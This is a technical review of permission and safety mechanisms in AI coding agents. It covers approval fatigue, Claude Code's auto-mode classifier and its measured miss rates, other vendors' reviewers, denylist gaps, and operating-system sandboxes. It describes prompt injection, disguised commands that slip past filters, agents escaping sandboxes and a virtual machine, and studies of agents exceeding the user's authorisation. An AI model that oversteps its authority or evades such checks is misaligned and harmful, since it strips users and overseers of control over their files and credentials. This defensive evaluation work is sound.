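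A user who saves an approval in a moment of inattention can grant a permission permanently. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that products not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

### Modes without prompts

Some users turn prompts off. Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's Full Access and Cursor's Run Everything let commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written their own allow rules for shell commands. Many of these rules permitted any command that ran code in a language such as Python, which amounts to permitting almost anything.

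OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no approvals. They argue that too many prompts harm security by driving users to such workarounds.

Bypass mode keeps a few checks besides the deny rules. For example, Claude Code normally still asks before deleting a folder it recognises as critical, such as the user's home folder. In the terminal, the harness refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some deletions.

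Unattended build systems have a better reason to avoid prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. These systems test and package software automatically, often every time a programmer submits a change. Skipping all checks keeps the job from stalling, and may be acceptable on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. But build systems often hold the credentials for publishing software, so an agent could do damage well beyond the machine it runs on.

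Claude Code also has a mode that refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user. A team using this mode lists in advance the commands a job needs. If the team forgets one, the job may fail, but the command doesn't run. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and it suits build systems well because their work is repetitive.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

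Auto mode is for people who want few interruptions but don't want to remove every check. It replaces most of the user's approvals with a classifier, here a separate language model that decides whether to block an action.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The harness first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits to files in the project, which the user can inspect and undo with version control. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's settings, go to the classifier, as do most other actions, including shell commands that aren't read-only, web requests and changes to files outside the project. While auto mode is on, the harness ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the review.

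The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions for Claude. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. It also leaves out tool results, which may contain prompt injections. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

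Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the chosen version can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

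Under its instructions, the classifier considers what an action would do as well as how the command is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then exceptions, then what the user authorised. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

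Reasoning about every action would be slow, so the classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. A persistent agent might keep trying, so the harness counts refusals. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, unattended runs ended when they reached this limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the agent continues without the blocked action. The harness also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a usable answer.

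Users can set limits in ordinary language, for example by telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block, but the limit can disappear if the harness condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

### Published error rates

A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it allows. Anthropic measured them on separate test sets:

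| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure matters most for everyday use, but it is also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

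In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmfully overeager. At a false-negative rate of 17%, the classifier would block about 8.3 of the 10 and allow 1.7. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would also block about four of the 990 harmless actions, for a total of about 12 refusals, two-thirds of them correct. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, there would still be about four false alarms, so most refusals would be mistakes.

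If a user refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would allow eight or nine of the 10. Someone who read every command carefully might do better than the classifier, and Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such users.

### Tests of auto mode during 2026

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), the first independent evaluation, used much harder cases. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the request left the permitted scope or risk unclear, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority.

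Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which skipped the classifier, as most such edits still do. When a command-line tool wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests. But the 17% figure can't be assumed to hold for vague instructions.

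Anthropic strengthened auto mode over the following months. It gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks and then tested the improved version, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

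In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

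Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all attacks on their own and left few for the classifier to stop. The test was also not adaptive, because it used a fixed set of attacks developed against an earlier Claude model.

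Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a classifier is better than constant approval requests. He notes that the 89% result still means 11% of dangerous commands get through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, though users and administrators could choose another mode.

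### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

Codex's Auto-review, released in April 2026, reviews fewer actions because most commands run in a sandbox without needing approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

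The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks actions users would allow, but the figure doesn't directly measure accuracy, since some users may have approved things they shouldn't have. On artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection figure covers attempts to run outside code or leak data, and falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletion and tampering. OpenAI says many of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

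In Trajectory Labs' test, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped a large share of the attacks that got past the model. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

Cursor's classifier, also called Auto-review, became the recommended default on 29 May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, it reviews calls that aren't on the allowlist and can't run in the sandbox. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe building a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of internal work, supplemented with artificial dangerous cases. They ran cases repeatedly, because a classifier that allows the same action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions.

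The classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many of the blocks were correct or how many harmful actions the classifier missed, so these figures show how convenient it is more than how safe it is. *Auto-review Run Mode*, an announcement on Cursor's forum, advises users who want strict control to keep to the allowlist and approve other calls themselves.

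Some users switched to Auto-review by accident. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, from July 2026 or later, a user complains that the setting keeps changing from allowlist to Auto-review. A reply explains that the approval prompt has a box for enabling Auto-review, ticked by default, so approving a command without unticking the box changes the setting.

### Classifiers compared with people

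A classifier's main advantage is that it can check the five-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, its block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. Unlike a regex filter, it can also take account of what the user asked for, so it can allow a deletion in one project and block the same command in another.

But the comparison depends on how people are working. In Yan's short simulation, the group that answered every prompt blocked slightly more overreach than a group with automated review. Each session had eighteen prompts, which may be few enough to read, while a coding agent can produce hundreds.

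Classifiers also make mistakes that are hard to predict, and the material they read may come from an attacker. The three vendors differ in what they let the classifier read. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before deciding. Reading a file helps a classifier judge a command that runs it, but also exposes the classifier to whatever a stranger has written there. OpenAI's testers found cases in which its reviewer could be misled, and the company does not expect such reviewers to provide firm guarantees.

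For most routine work, the evidence favours a classifier over a long series of prompts. The evidence is weaker for ambiguous instructions and for rare actions with severe consequences, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code's "ask" rules make this practical because they still produce a prompt in auto mode. For example, a user can require a prompt before every release to customers and leave routine commands to the classifier.

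## June and July 2026: measuring how much denylists miss

Most of the failures in coding agents' command checks happened because the harness misinterpreted a command or recognised only one way of writing it. Developers can correct such mistakes one at a time. In June 2026, Chen and Lin examined how well a denylist works when the harness applies it perfectly and it can fail only by omitting commands. They tested 1,709 denylists from public software projects. For every kind of file operation they studied, most of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it.

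One example comes from an open-source project that wanted to stop Claude Code from printing files where programmers often keep passwords. Its denylist has six rules, each naming a familiar program for displaying or searching text. Many other programs can print a file, including some that people normally use to copy or compare files.

Anthropic's own list had a similar gap. Claude Code has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, which it uses to find the allow rules that auto mode should ignore. Chen and Lin worked out the list's contents by experiment, found that it omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and reported this to Anthropic.

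### Fully and incompletely blocked operations

To count what a denylist misses, Chen and Lin first defined the operations it is meant to block by their effect on the computer's files. Deleting a particular file is one operation, even if dozens of programs on the computer can do it. They studied seven operations: printing a file's contents, writing to a file, creating one, deleting one, copying one, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group.

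A list targets an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it. A targeted operation is fully blocked if the list blocks every command on the computer that performs it, and incompletely blocked otherwise. (The paper's formula for full blocking contains a stray negation that would reverse the definition, but the accompanying text is clear.) Operations that a list doesn't target don't count against it, because its author may have been willing to allow them.

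Suppose a computer has five programs, A to E, that can delete a file, and four projects each have a denylist.

| Denylist | Programs it forbids | Deletion | Programs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Incompletely blocked | 3 |
| 2 | A | Incompletely blocked | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D and E | Fully blocked | 0 |
| 4 | None of the five | Not targeted | Not counted |

Two of the three lists that target deletion block it incompletely, a rate of 67%. The rate doesn't account for the size of each gap, so a list that missed only program E would count the same as one that missed four programs.

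### How the researchers tested the lists

Chen and Lin collected the lists from settings files on GitHub for three agents. They took 573 lists for OpenCode (an open-source agent), 136 for Codex, and a random sample of 1,000 from the 24,453 projects that had one for Claude Code. Together the lists contained 13,332 rules, about eight each. Most of the projects were obscure, and only 11 had 1,000 or more stars.

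Checking every program on a computer by hand would have taken far too long, so Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve, which uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

1. The model reads a program's documentation and proposes operations that the program could perform on its own, with the arguments it would need.
2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox and checks the result. To test for reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for the marker in the program's output. To test for deletion, it checks whether the file is gone.
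3. If a proposal fails, the model receives the error message and can try to correct it, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve compares what the unlisted programs can do with the operations that each denylist targets.

Models tend to invent command options that don't exist, so Chen and Lin ran the commands in a sandbox and counted only the bypasses that worked. The full evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an agent's developers could easily afford to repeat it for every release.

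Among the denylists that targeted a given operation, the share that blocked it incompletely ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across the seven operations. The projects with the most stars had the lowest rates of incomplete blocking for four of the operations, but 11 projects are too few to conclude much. For every operation, the rate was above 44% in each popularity group and above 46% for each of the three agents.

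### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three possible causes. The simplest is that people who write denylists don't know all the programs on their computers. Chen and Lin checked this against usage statistics from Debian, a version of Linux, and found that less popular programs were more likely to get past the lists, though popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

Authors may also leave a program off the list on purpose because they need it for something else. Chen and Lin found that programs able to perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs that could perform only one. They treat this as confirmation, but it is fairly weak evidence of what the list authors intended, because a program that can do more things has more chances to get past a list even if the list's author never thought about that program.

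The paper rejects the idea that denylist authors overlook programs whose abilities are hard to guess. It tests this idea using short community-written summaries of each program's common uses. Among programs whose summary mentioned an operation, 40.1% were bypasses for it, compared with 5.7% of the others. However, the others include all the programs that can't perform the operation, which lowers their percentage. A better test would compare only programs that can perform the operation and check whether denylist authors more often missed those whose summaries didn't mention it.

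### The cost of completing a denylist

Chen and Lin also counted how many programs an author would have to add to block each operation fully.

| Operation | Average number to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Print a file's contents | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
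| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

To close every gap in the operations it targeted, a list needed 180 more programs on average, and one needed 603.

A script could add the 217 names to the denylist, but that would block many programs a coding agent needs, since most useful programs read files. The list would also go out of date whenever the user installed a new program that reads files.

Blocking reads with a rule that names the file is easier than listing every program that could open it. Anthropic recommends this for files that hold secrets. A single rule can cover Claude Code's own file tools and the shell programs that the harness recognises as reading files. This would work better than the six rules in the password example, but it still misses a search through a whole folder, because the file's name doesn't appear in the command.

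Another option is to judge a command by its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) describes a design in which an approver considers a command's consequences before the system commits them, and the system can restore the workspace to an earlier snapshot. This is close to Chen and Lin's definition of an operation. The design depends on a secure container, because restoring a snapshot can't recall data already sent over the network.

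### How far the figures can be trusted

All the tests ran on one Debian image with its standard programs. A Mac has a different set, and a programmer's computer usually has many more than a fresh installation, so denylists probably miss more there. The tests also left out network operations, such as uploading a file, because these would have required simulated servers. The results therefore don't show how well denylists prevent leaks.

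Chen and Lin call their figures a lower bound because the model may not have found every bypass. That is true under their definition, but they inferred each denylist author's intent from the rules alone. Someone who forbids deleting whole folders may not mind if the agent deletes a single file. Chen and Lin could still count that list as having a gap, which would overstate the problem.

The user or a classifier may still refuse a command that gets past a denylist. Chen and Lin give the denylist so much weight because they expect tired users to approve nearly everything.

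### A survey of eleven agents

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the checks built into eleven popular open-source agents, rather than the user-written lists that Chen and Lin studied. It concludes that ten of the agents leave a gap between the model's command and the shell. Adversa sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it describes its methods in some detail. Its researchers looked for each agent's check in the source code and ran any they found on a set of disguised or unusual commands. They then tried complete attacks, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read planted instructions while operating the agent.

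The ten agents differ a great deal:

| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Goose | Patterns compared with the raw text of the command | Hermes failed on every class of disguise, OpenCode in 16 of 16 cases, Goose in 22 of 23 |
| Roo Code, Cline (optional check) | Patterns compared after splitting the command into words | Roo Code failed in 4 of 18 cases, Cline in 2 of 13 |
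| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | User approval only | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | Container | Host protected unless the user turns the container off |

Hermes Agent's list of about 30 patterns made little difference because the shell still rewrote each command after the check. Roo Code and Cline did much better because they first split the command into words, roughly as the shell would. They still missed some commands nested inside quoted text and some ordinary programs with destructive options.

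SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reported that only one of the eleven agents blocked all the tricks. Counting OpenHands and SWE-agent with the others is misleading, because a container can protect the host without blocking the tricks. In Adversa's test of SWE-agent's default setting, a destructive command ran inside the container and left the host's files unchanged. However, a container won't protect a project folder that the user has shared with it.

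Adversa says the attacks also had preconditions. The model had to cooperate. Sonnet refused when the researchers asked it directly to run a destructive command, but complied when the command looked like part of a routine job, such as building the project. The command also had to run without human approval, or with the container switched off. The attacks on Roo Code and Cline worked only if the user had already allowed a program for finding files, as many programmers do. Adversa tested only one model, so its results don't show how often such attacks would succeed in general.

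The developers of two of the agents with the weakest filters don't present those filters as strong protection. Hermes Agent's security policy calls any such check "a heuristic operating on an attacker-influenced string" and says that only the operating system is a security boundary. OpenCode's *Security* says its permission prompts help users stay aware of what the agent is doing and are not designed to isolate it.

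### How Continue checks a command

The eleventh agent was Continue, which programmers can use in a code editor or a terminal. Its check gives one of three verdicts: run the command, ask the user, or refuse whatever permissions the user has set. It has five steps:

1. **Split the command into words**, removing quotation marks as the shell would. This exposes a program name that quotation marks had disguised.
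2. **Look for variables.** The shell will replace a variable with other text, so Continue asks the user if it finds one.
3. **Check nested commands** in the same way. The whole command can't get a more permissive verdict than the command inside it.
4. **See where output goes.** If one program passes its output to a shell or a language interpreter, Continue asks the user, because the output could be code.
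5. **Compare the command with a short list** of plainly destructive ones, and refuse any that match.

The second and fourth steps identify cases in which the command's text isn't enough to decide, and leave the decision to the user. Because they don't try to predict what the command will do, they are much simpler than a filter that has to recognise every way of disguising a command.

Adversa gave the check 21 disguised or unusual commands, and it let none run without permission. In complete attacks on the default mode, Continue refused or asked permission for all 24 commands. Adversa still found gaps similar to those in Roo Code and Cline. The check could miss a command nested inside a quoted argument, or an ordinary program run with a destructive option that wasn't on the list.

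The check also prompts the user about harmless commands, such as one that refers to the home folder through a variable or names a new folder after today's date. Adversa expects several unnecessary prompts per session and admits that they encourage people to turn on automatic approval.

That is a serious drawback, because in automatic mode Continue's terminal version ran commands with an "ask" verdict without asking the user. Continue refused six of the 24 commands, and the other 18 ran or would have run. In this mode the user depended entirely on the fifth step, a denylist.

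In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-76072 Detail* reported that this denylist omitted some programs that can destroy files and several folders that often hold users' data. An injected instruction could therefore make an unattended agent delete the user's files. Such gaps are roughly what Chen and Lin's results would predict. Adversa had said the list covered some of the folders that NVD says it omits, and neither account explains the discrepancy. VulnCheck's *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist* rates the severity at 8.3 and lists no fixed version.

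A fix from the original developers is unlikely. By 18 June, before Adversa recommended the design, Continue (2026) had described its code as read-only and no longer maintained. Cursor has since acquired Continue. The code remains available, and Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the check in two days. Anyone who does should make it refuse, or at least pause, when it would normally ask but nobody is there to answer.

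### Do denylists still prevent accidents?

The usual defence of denylists is that they can be useful without stopping every harmful command, because a confused model will probably use the most common one. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes command rules as an extra layer for commands that would run outside the sandbox, but users sometimes rely on such rules alone. One common misunderstanding listed in *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, is that a deny rule means an agent can never delete the user's files.

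In the earlier example, suppose an agent makes 100 mistaken deletions, 97 of them with program A or B. The denylist that forbids A and B would stop 97, even though it omits three of the five programs. An attacker who had read the list would use C every time, and the list would stop none of the deletions. Chen and Lin's percentages don't measure how well denylists prevent accidents, because they are based on which programs are available, not how often agents use each one.

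To measure how much denylists miss, researchers would need a record of the exact harmful commands that agents issue by mistake during ordinary work. They would also need to know which of these a typical denylist would match, what the agent did after each refusal, and how many harmless commands the list refused. Collections of incident reports can't be used to measure this, because nobody reports an accident that a denylist prevented.

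Some recent benchmarks come close to measuring how much denylists miss. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents harmless tasks and records anything they do beyond what the user authorised. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the results of about 7,500 runs. Claude Code never exceeded its authorisation when the prompt stated what was authorised, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left this out. A test of denylists should therefore leave the statement out, or there may be almost no accidents for the lists to catch.

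Vague requests produce far more mistakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions about software projects and live systems. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, the agents changed something they shouldn't have or went further than they should. The researchers made the instructions vague on purpose, so this isn't the accident rate in normal use, but a denylist would have many mistakes to stop under these conditions.

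*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) may have the most suitable data for measuring what denylists miss. It tests language models as permission checkers on 143 actions that went beyond the user's authority and 84 that didn't. All the unauthorised actions came from harmless requests. Someone could run Chen and Lin's 1,709 denylists on the same actions and count how many of the 143 each list blocks and how many of the 84 it wrongly blocks. Live tests would then show whether an agent gives up after being blocked or tries another way to do the same thing.

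Denylists will probably do worst when the agent runs the right command on the wrong target. Restarting the wrong server uses the same program as restarting the right one, so a rule that forbids the program would block both.

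## October 2025 to December 2026: sandboxes enforced by the operating system

The kernel, the core of the operating system, receives much the same request to delete a file however the command is worded. Every deletion program missing from the denylists that Chen and Lin tested still needs the kernel to remove the file, so a single limit there applies to all of them and to scripts.

Anthropic added a sandbox enforced by the operating system to Claude Code in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's editor on macOS now use one by default. Such a sandbox greatly reduces the damage a misled agent can do directly. Many of the failures researchers published in 2026 involved something outside the sandbox, such as another program that trusted the agent's files or an approved website that passed on data.

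### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Anthropic built the sandbox from two existing tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the disk, in which some folders can be read-only or missing altogether. Seatbelt is part of macOS and compares a program's requests with a written profile of rules. A shell command then runs as follows:

1. The harness starts the shell inside the sandbox.
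2. Every program the shell starts inherits the same limits, and so does any program that one of those starts in turn.
3. When a program asks for a file, the kernel lets it read, but lets it write only in the working directory.
4. When a program tries to use the network, it can reach only a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the site's name with a list of approved sites and asks the user about any new one.

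In the earlier example, an agent runs a project's tests with a short, familiar command. If code in the test files tries to delete a folder outside the project, the kernel blocks the deletion and the test fails with an error. Neither the user nor the harness has to detect the code beforehand. But the code can still delete the project itself, because the agent needs write access to it.

Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent could exploit the absence of one to get around the other. Without a network limit, a compromised agent could read the user's login keys for other computers and send them to an attacker. Without a file limit, it could change a file that some unrestricted program uses and reach the network through that program.

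Commands can read files outside the project by default, so protecting secrets depends heavily on the network limit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would work in this situation. Under the default file settings, only the network limit could have stopped the theft, and it could have failed if the colleague had approved the unfamiliar site when asked.

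### Fewer approval prompts

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents the sandbox as an alternative to asking permission for each shell command. The user sets the limits in advance, and the agent can work inside them without interruption. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84%.

The figure measures how often Claude Code interrupts people, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. The reduction is still useful for safety if it removes requests users would have approved without reading. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment, but the prompts a sandbox removes are for actions the operating system already limits.

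### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

A sandbox protects only users who have it enabled, and the main coding agents differ in this respect. The table combines Plaskett's findings from May 2026 with documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Product | On by default | Where commands can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the terminal | No | Project folder, once the user turns the sandbox on | Approved sites |
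| Codex | Yes | Project folder | None |
| Cursor's editor on macOS | Yes | Project folder | A default list of trusted sites |

Codex has the strictest default. Network access is off, so a programmer who wants it to download a software library must give permission or change the settings. If the user turns network access on, Codex can send the traffic through a proxy with its own rules about destinations. Those rules also apply to any programs that a command starts. Cursor's list of trusted sites makes common downloads easier but gives a compromised agent more places to send data.

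Plaskett found that Claude Code's sandbox was available on Windows only if the user ran Claude Code in WSL2, which provides a Linux system inside Windows. Users of the sandbox can choose whether commands inside it run automatically or need the usual approval.

The sandbox also covers only some of an agent's tools. In Claude Code it applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while the file and web tools depend on the harness's permission rules. An agent with a sandboxed shell can therefore still do harm if the harness checks a file path incorrectly, as happened in 2025.

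All the agents Plaskett reviewed provide some way to run a command outside the sandbox, because a legitimate task may need a file or service that the sandbox blocks. Codex asks the user when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the restrictions. The user's attention then matters as much as it did before the sandbox existed, although there are fewer requests to read.

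Organisations can prevent users from running Codex without a sandbox. OpenAI requires its own staff to use one of two sandboxed modes, and its network policy blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Users who regularly work in several folders can add them to the list of places where Codex may write, which is usually safer than turning off the sandbox whenever a command needs one of those folders.

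### Containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes in these coding agents share the user's kernel and much of the user's disk. A container also shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, but has its own files and list of running programs. A flaw in that kernel could let a program escape from the container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A program that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

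Anthropic has used all three arrangements. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in containers on Anthropic's servers, with an extra layer called gVisor that handles many of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Container for claude.ai | Virtual machine for Cowork |
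|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The user's own | The server's, behind gVisor | A separate Linux kernel |
| Access to the user's files | Can read widely and write in the project | None | The folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder |
| Delay | Very little | Time to start the container | Time to start a whole system |
| Main drawback | The user must judge requests for exceptions | No lasting workspace | Harder to run and monitor |

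Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork partly because its users are less likely than programmers to understand shell commands. Someone preparing a presentation, for example, probably can't judge whether a command deserves an exception. The virtual machine also kept the user's credentials out of the agent's reach. They stayed in the host's password store, and the virtual machine received only a limited session token, which Anthropic could revoke separately.

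In the first version of Cowork, no process outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop that runs the model onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude could then respond when the virtual machine failed and help the user find the cause. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be small, since the virtual machine still limited the code that the agent ran.

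Local tool servers also moved out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there, updates could break them, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host. They now run like other software the user installs, so a harmful one could do damage that the virtual machine would have prevented. An organisation's administrators decide which ones to permit.

Isolation also hides the agent from security software. Many companies run programs that monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack, and these programs could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

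OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-written code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. This is easier on a company's servers than on a programmer's laptop, where the agent often needs the user's tools and files.

### An escape from a virtual machine

In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had got Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine on a Mac. They used CVE-2026-46331, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have. Once outside, the agent could reach the Mac's files, potentially including login keys and cloud credentials.

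Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. Anthropic had reportedly started running Cowork in the cloud by default, which removed the immediate danger to the user's computer. According to SC Media UK, people who still ran it locally remained exposed. Accomplish AI advised them to restrict the folders Cowork could reach and to use strict system protections.

Such a flaw would normally give a program control of only the virtual machine. Anthropic had written in May that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms were outside the Linux kernel and would still work after such a takeover. The advice about folders suggests that the escape also depended on what the Mac shared with the virtual machine. If so, updating the kernel would fix the flaw the researchers used, but users who granted broad folder access would remain vulnerable to another kernel flaw.

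The case also complicates a lesson from Anthropic's own incidents, in which standard isolation software held up well while the parts its engineers wrote themselves failed. That is a good reason to use established components, but even the Linux kernel, one of the most established, contained a flaw that helped an agent escape.

### Files that trusted programs run later

A sandboxed agent can write in the project folder, and many programs outside the sandbox read files there. Some of those files, such as Git settings or a code editor's list of project tasks, can tell a program what to run. If the agent alters one of them, its code can run outside the sandbox even though the agent never left. Auto-GPT's container failed this way in 2023, when a program on the host trusted files that the agent could change.

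Cursor had a flaw of this kind in February 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how an agent controlled by an injected instruction could change poorly protected Git settings. Git would later run the attacker's code outside the sandbox, without any action by the user. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5.

In July, the security firm Pillar Security published seven findings in four products. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) says that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use. Four plainly fit that description. The other three involved a Docker service, a list of supposedly safe commands, and a sandbox whose rules were too permissive.

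| Product | What failed | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a Python program that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | Path rules missed Git settings stored under an unusual folder name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a project's settings file without approval | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |
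| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything its rules did not forbid | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex | The harness approved a Git command by name and ignored its options | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give work to Docker, which ran it outside the sandbox | Fixed |

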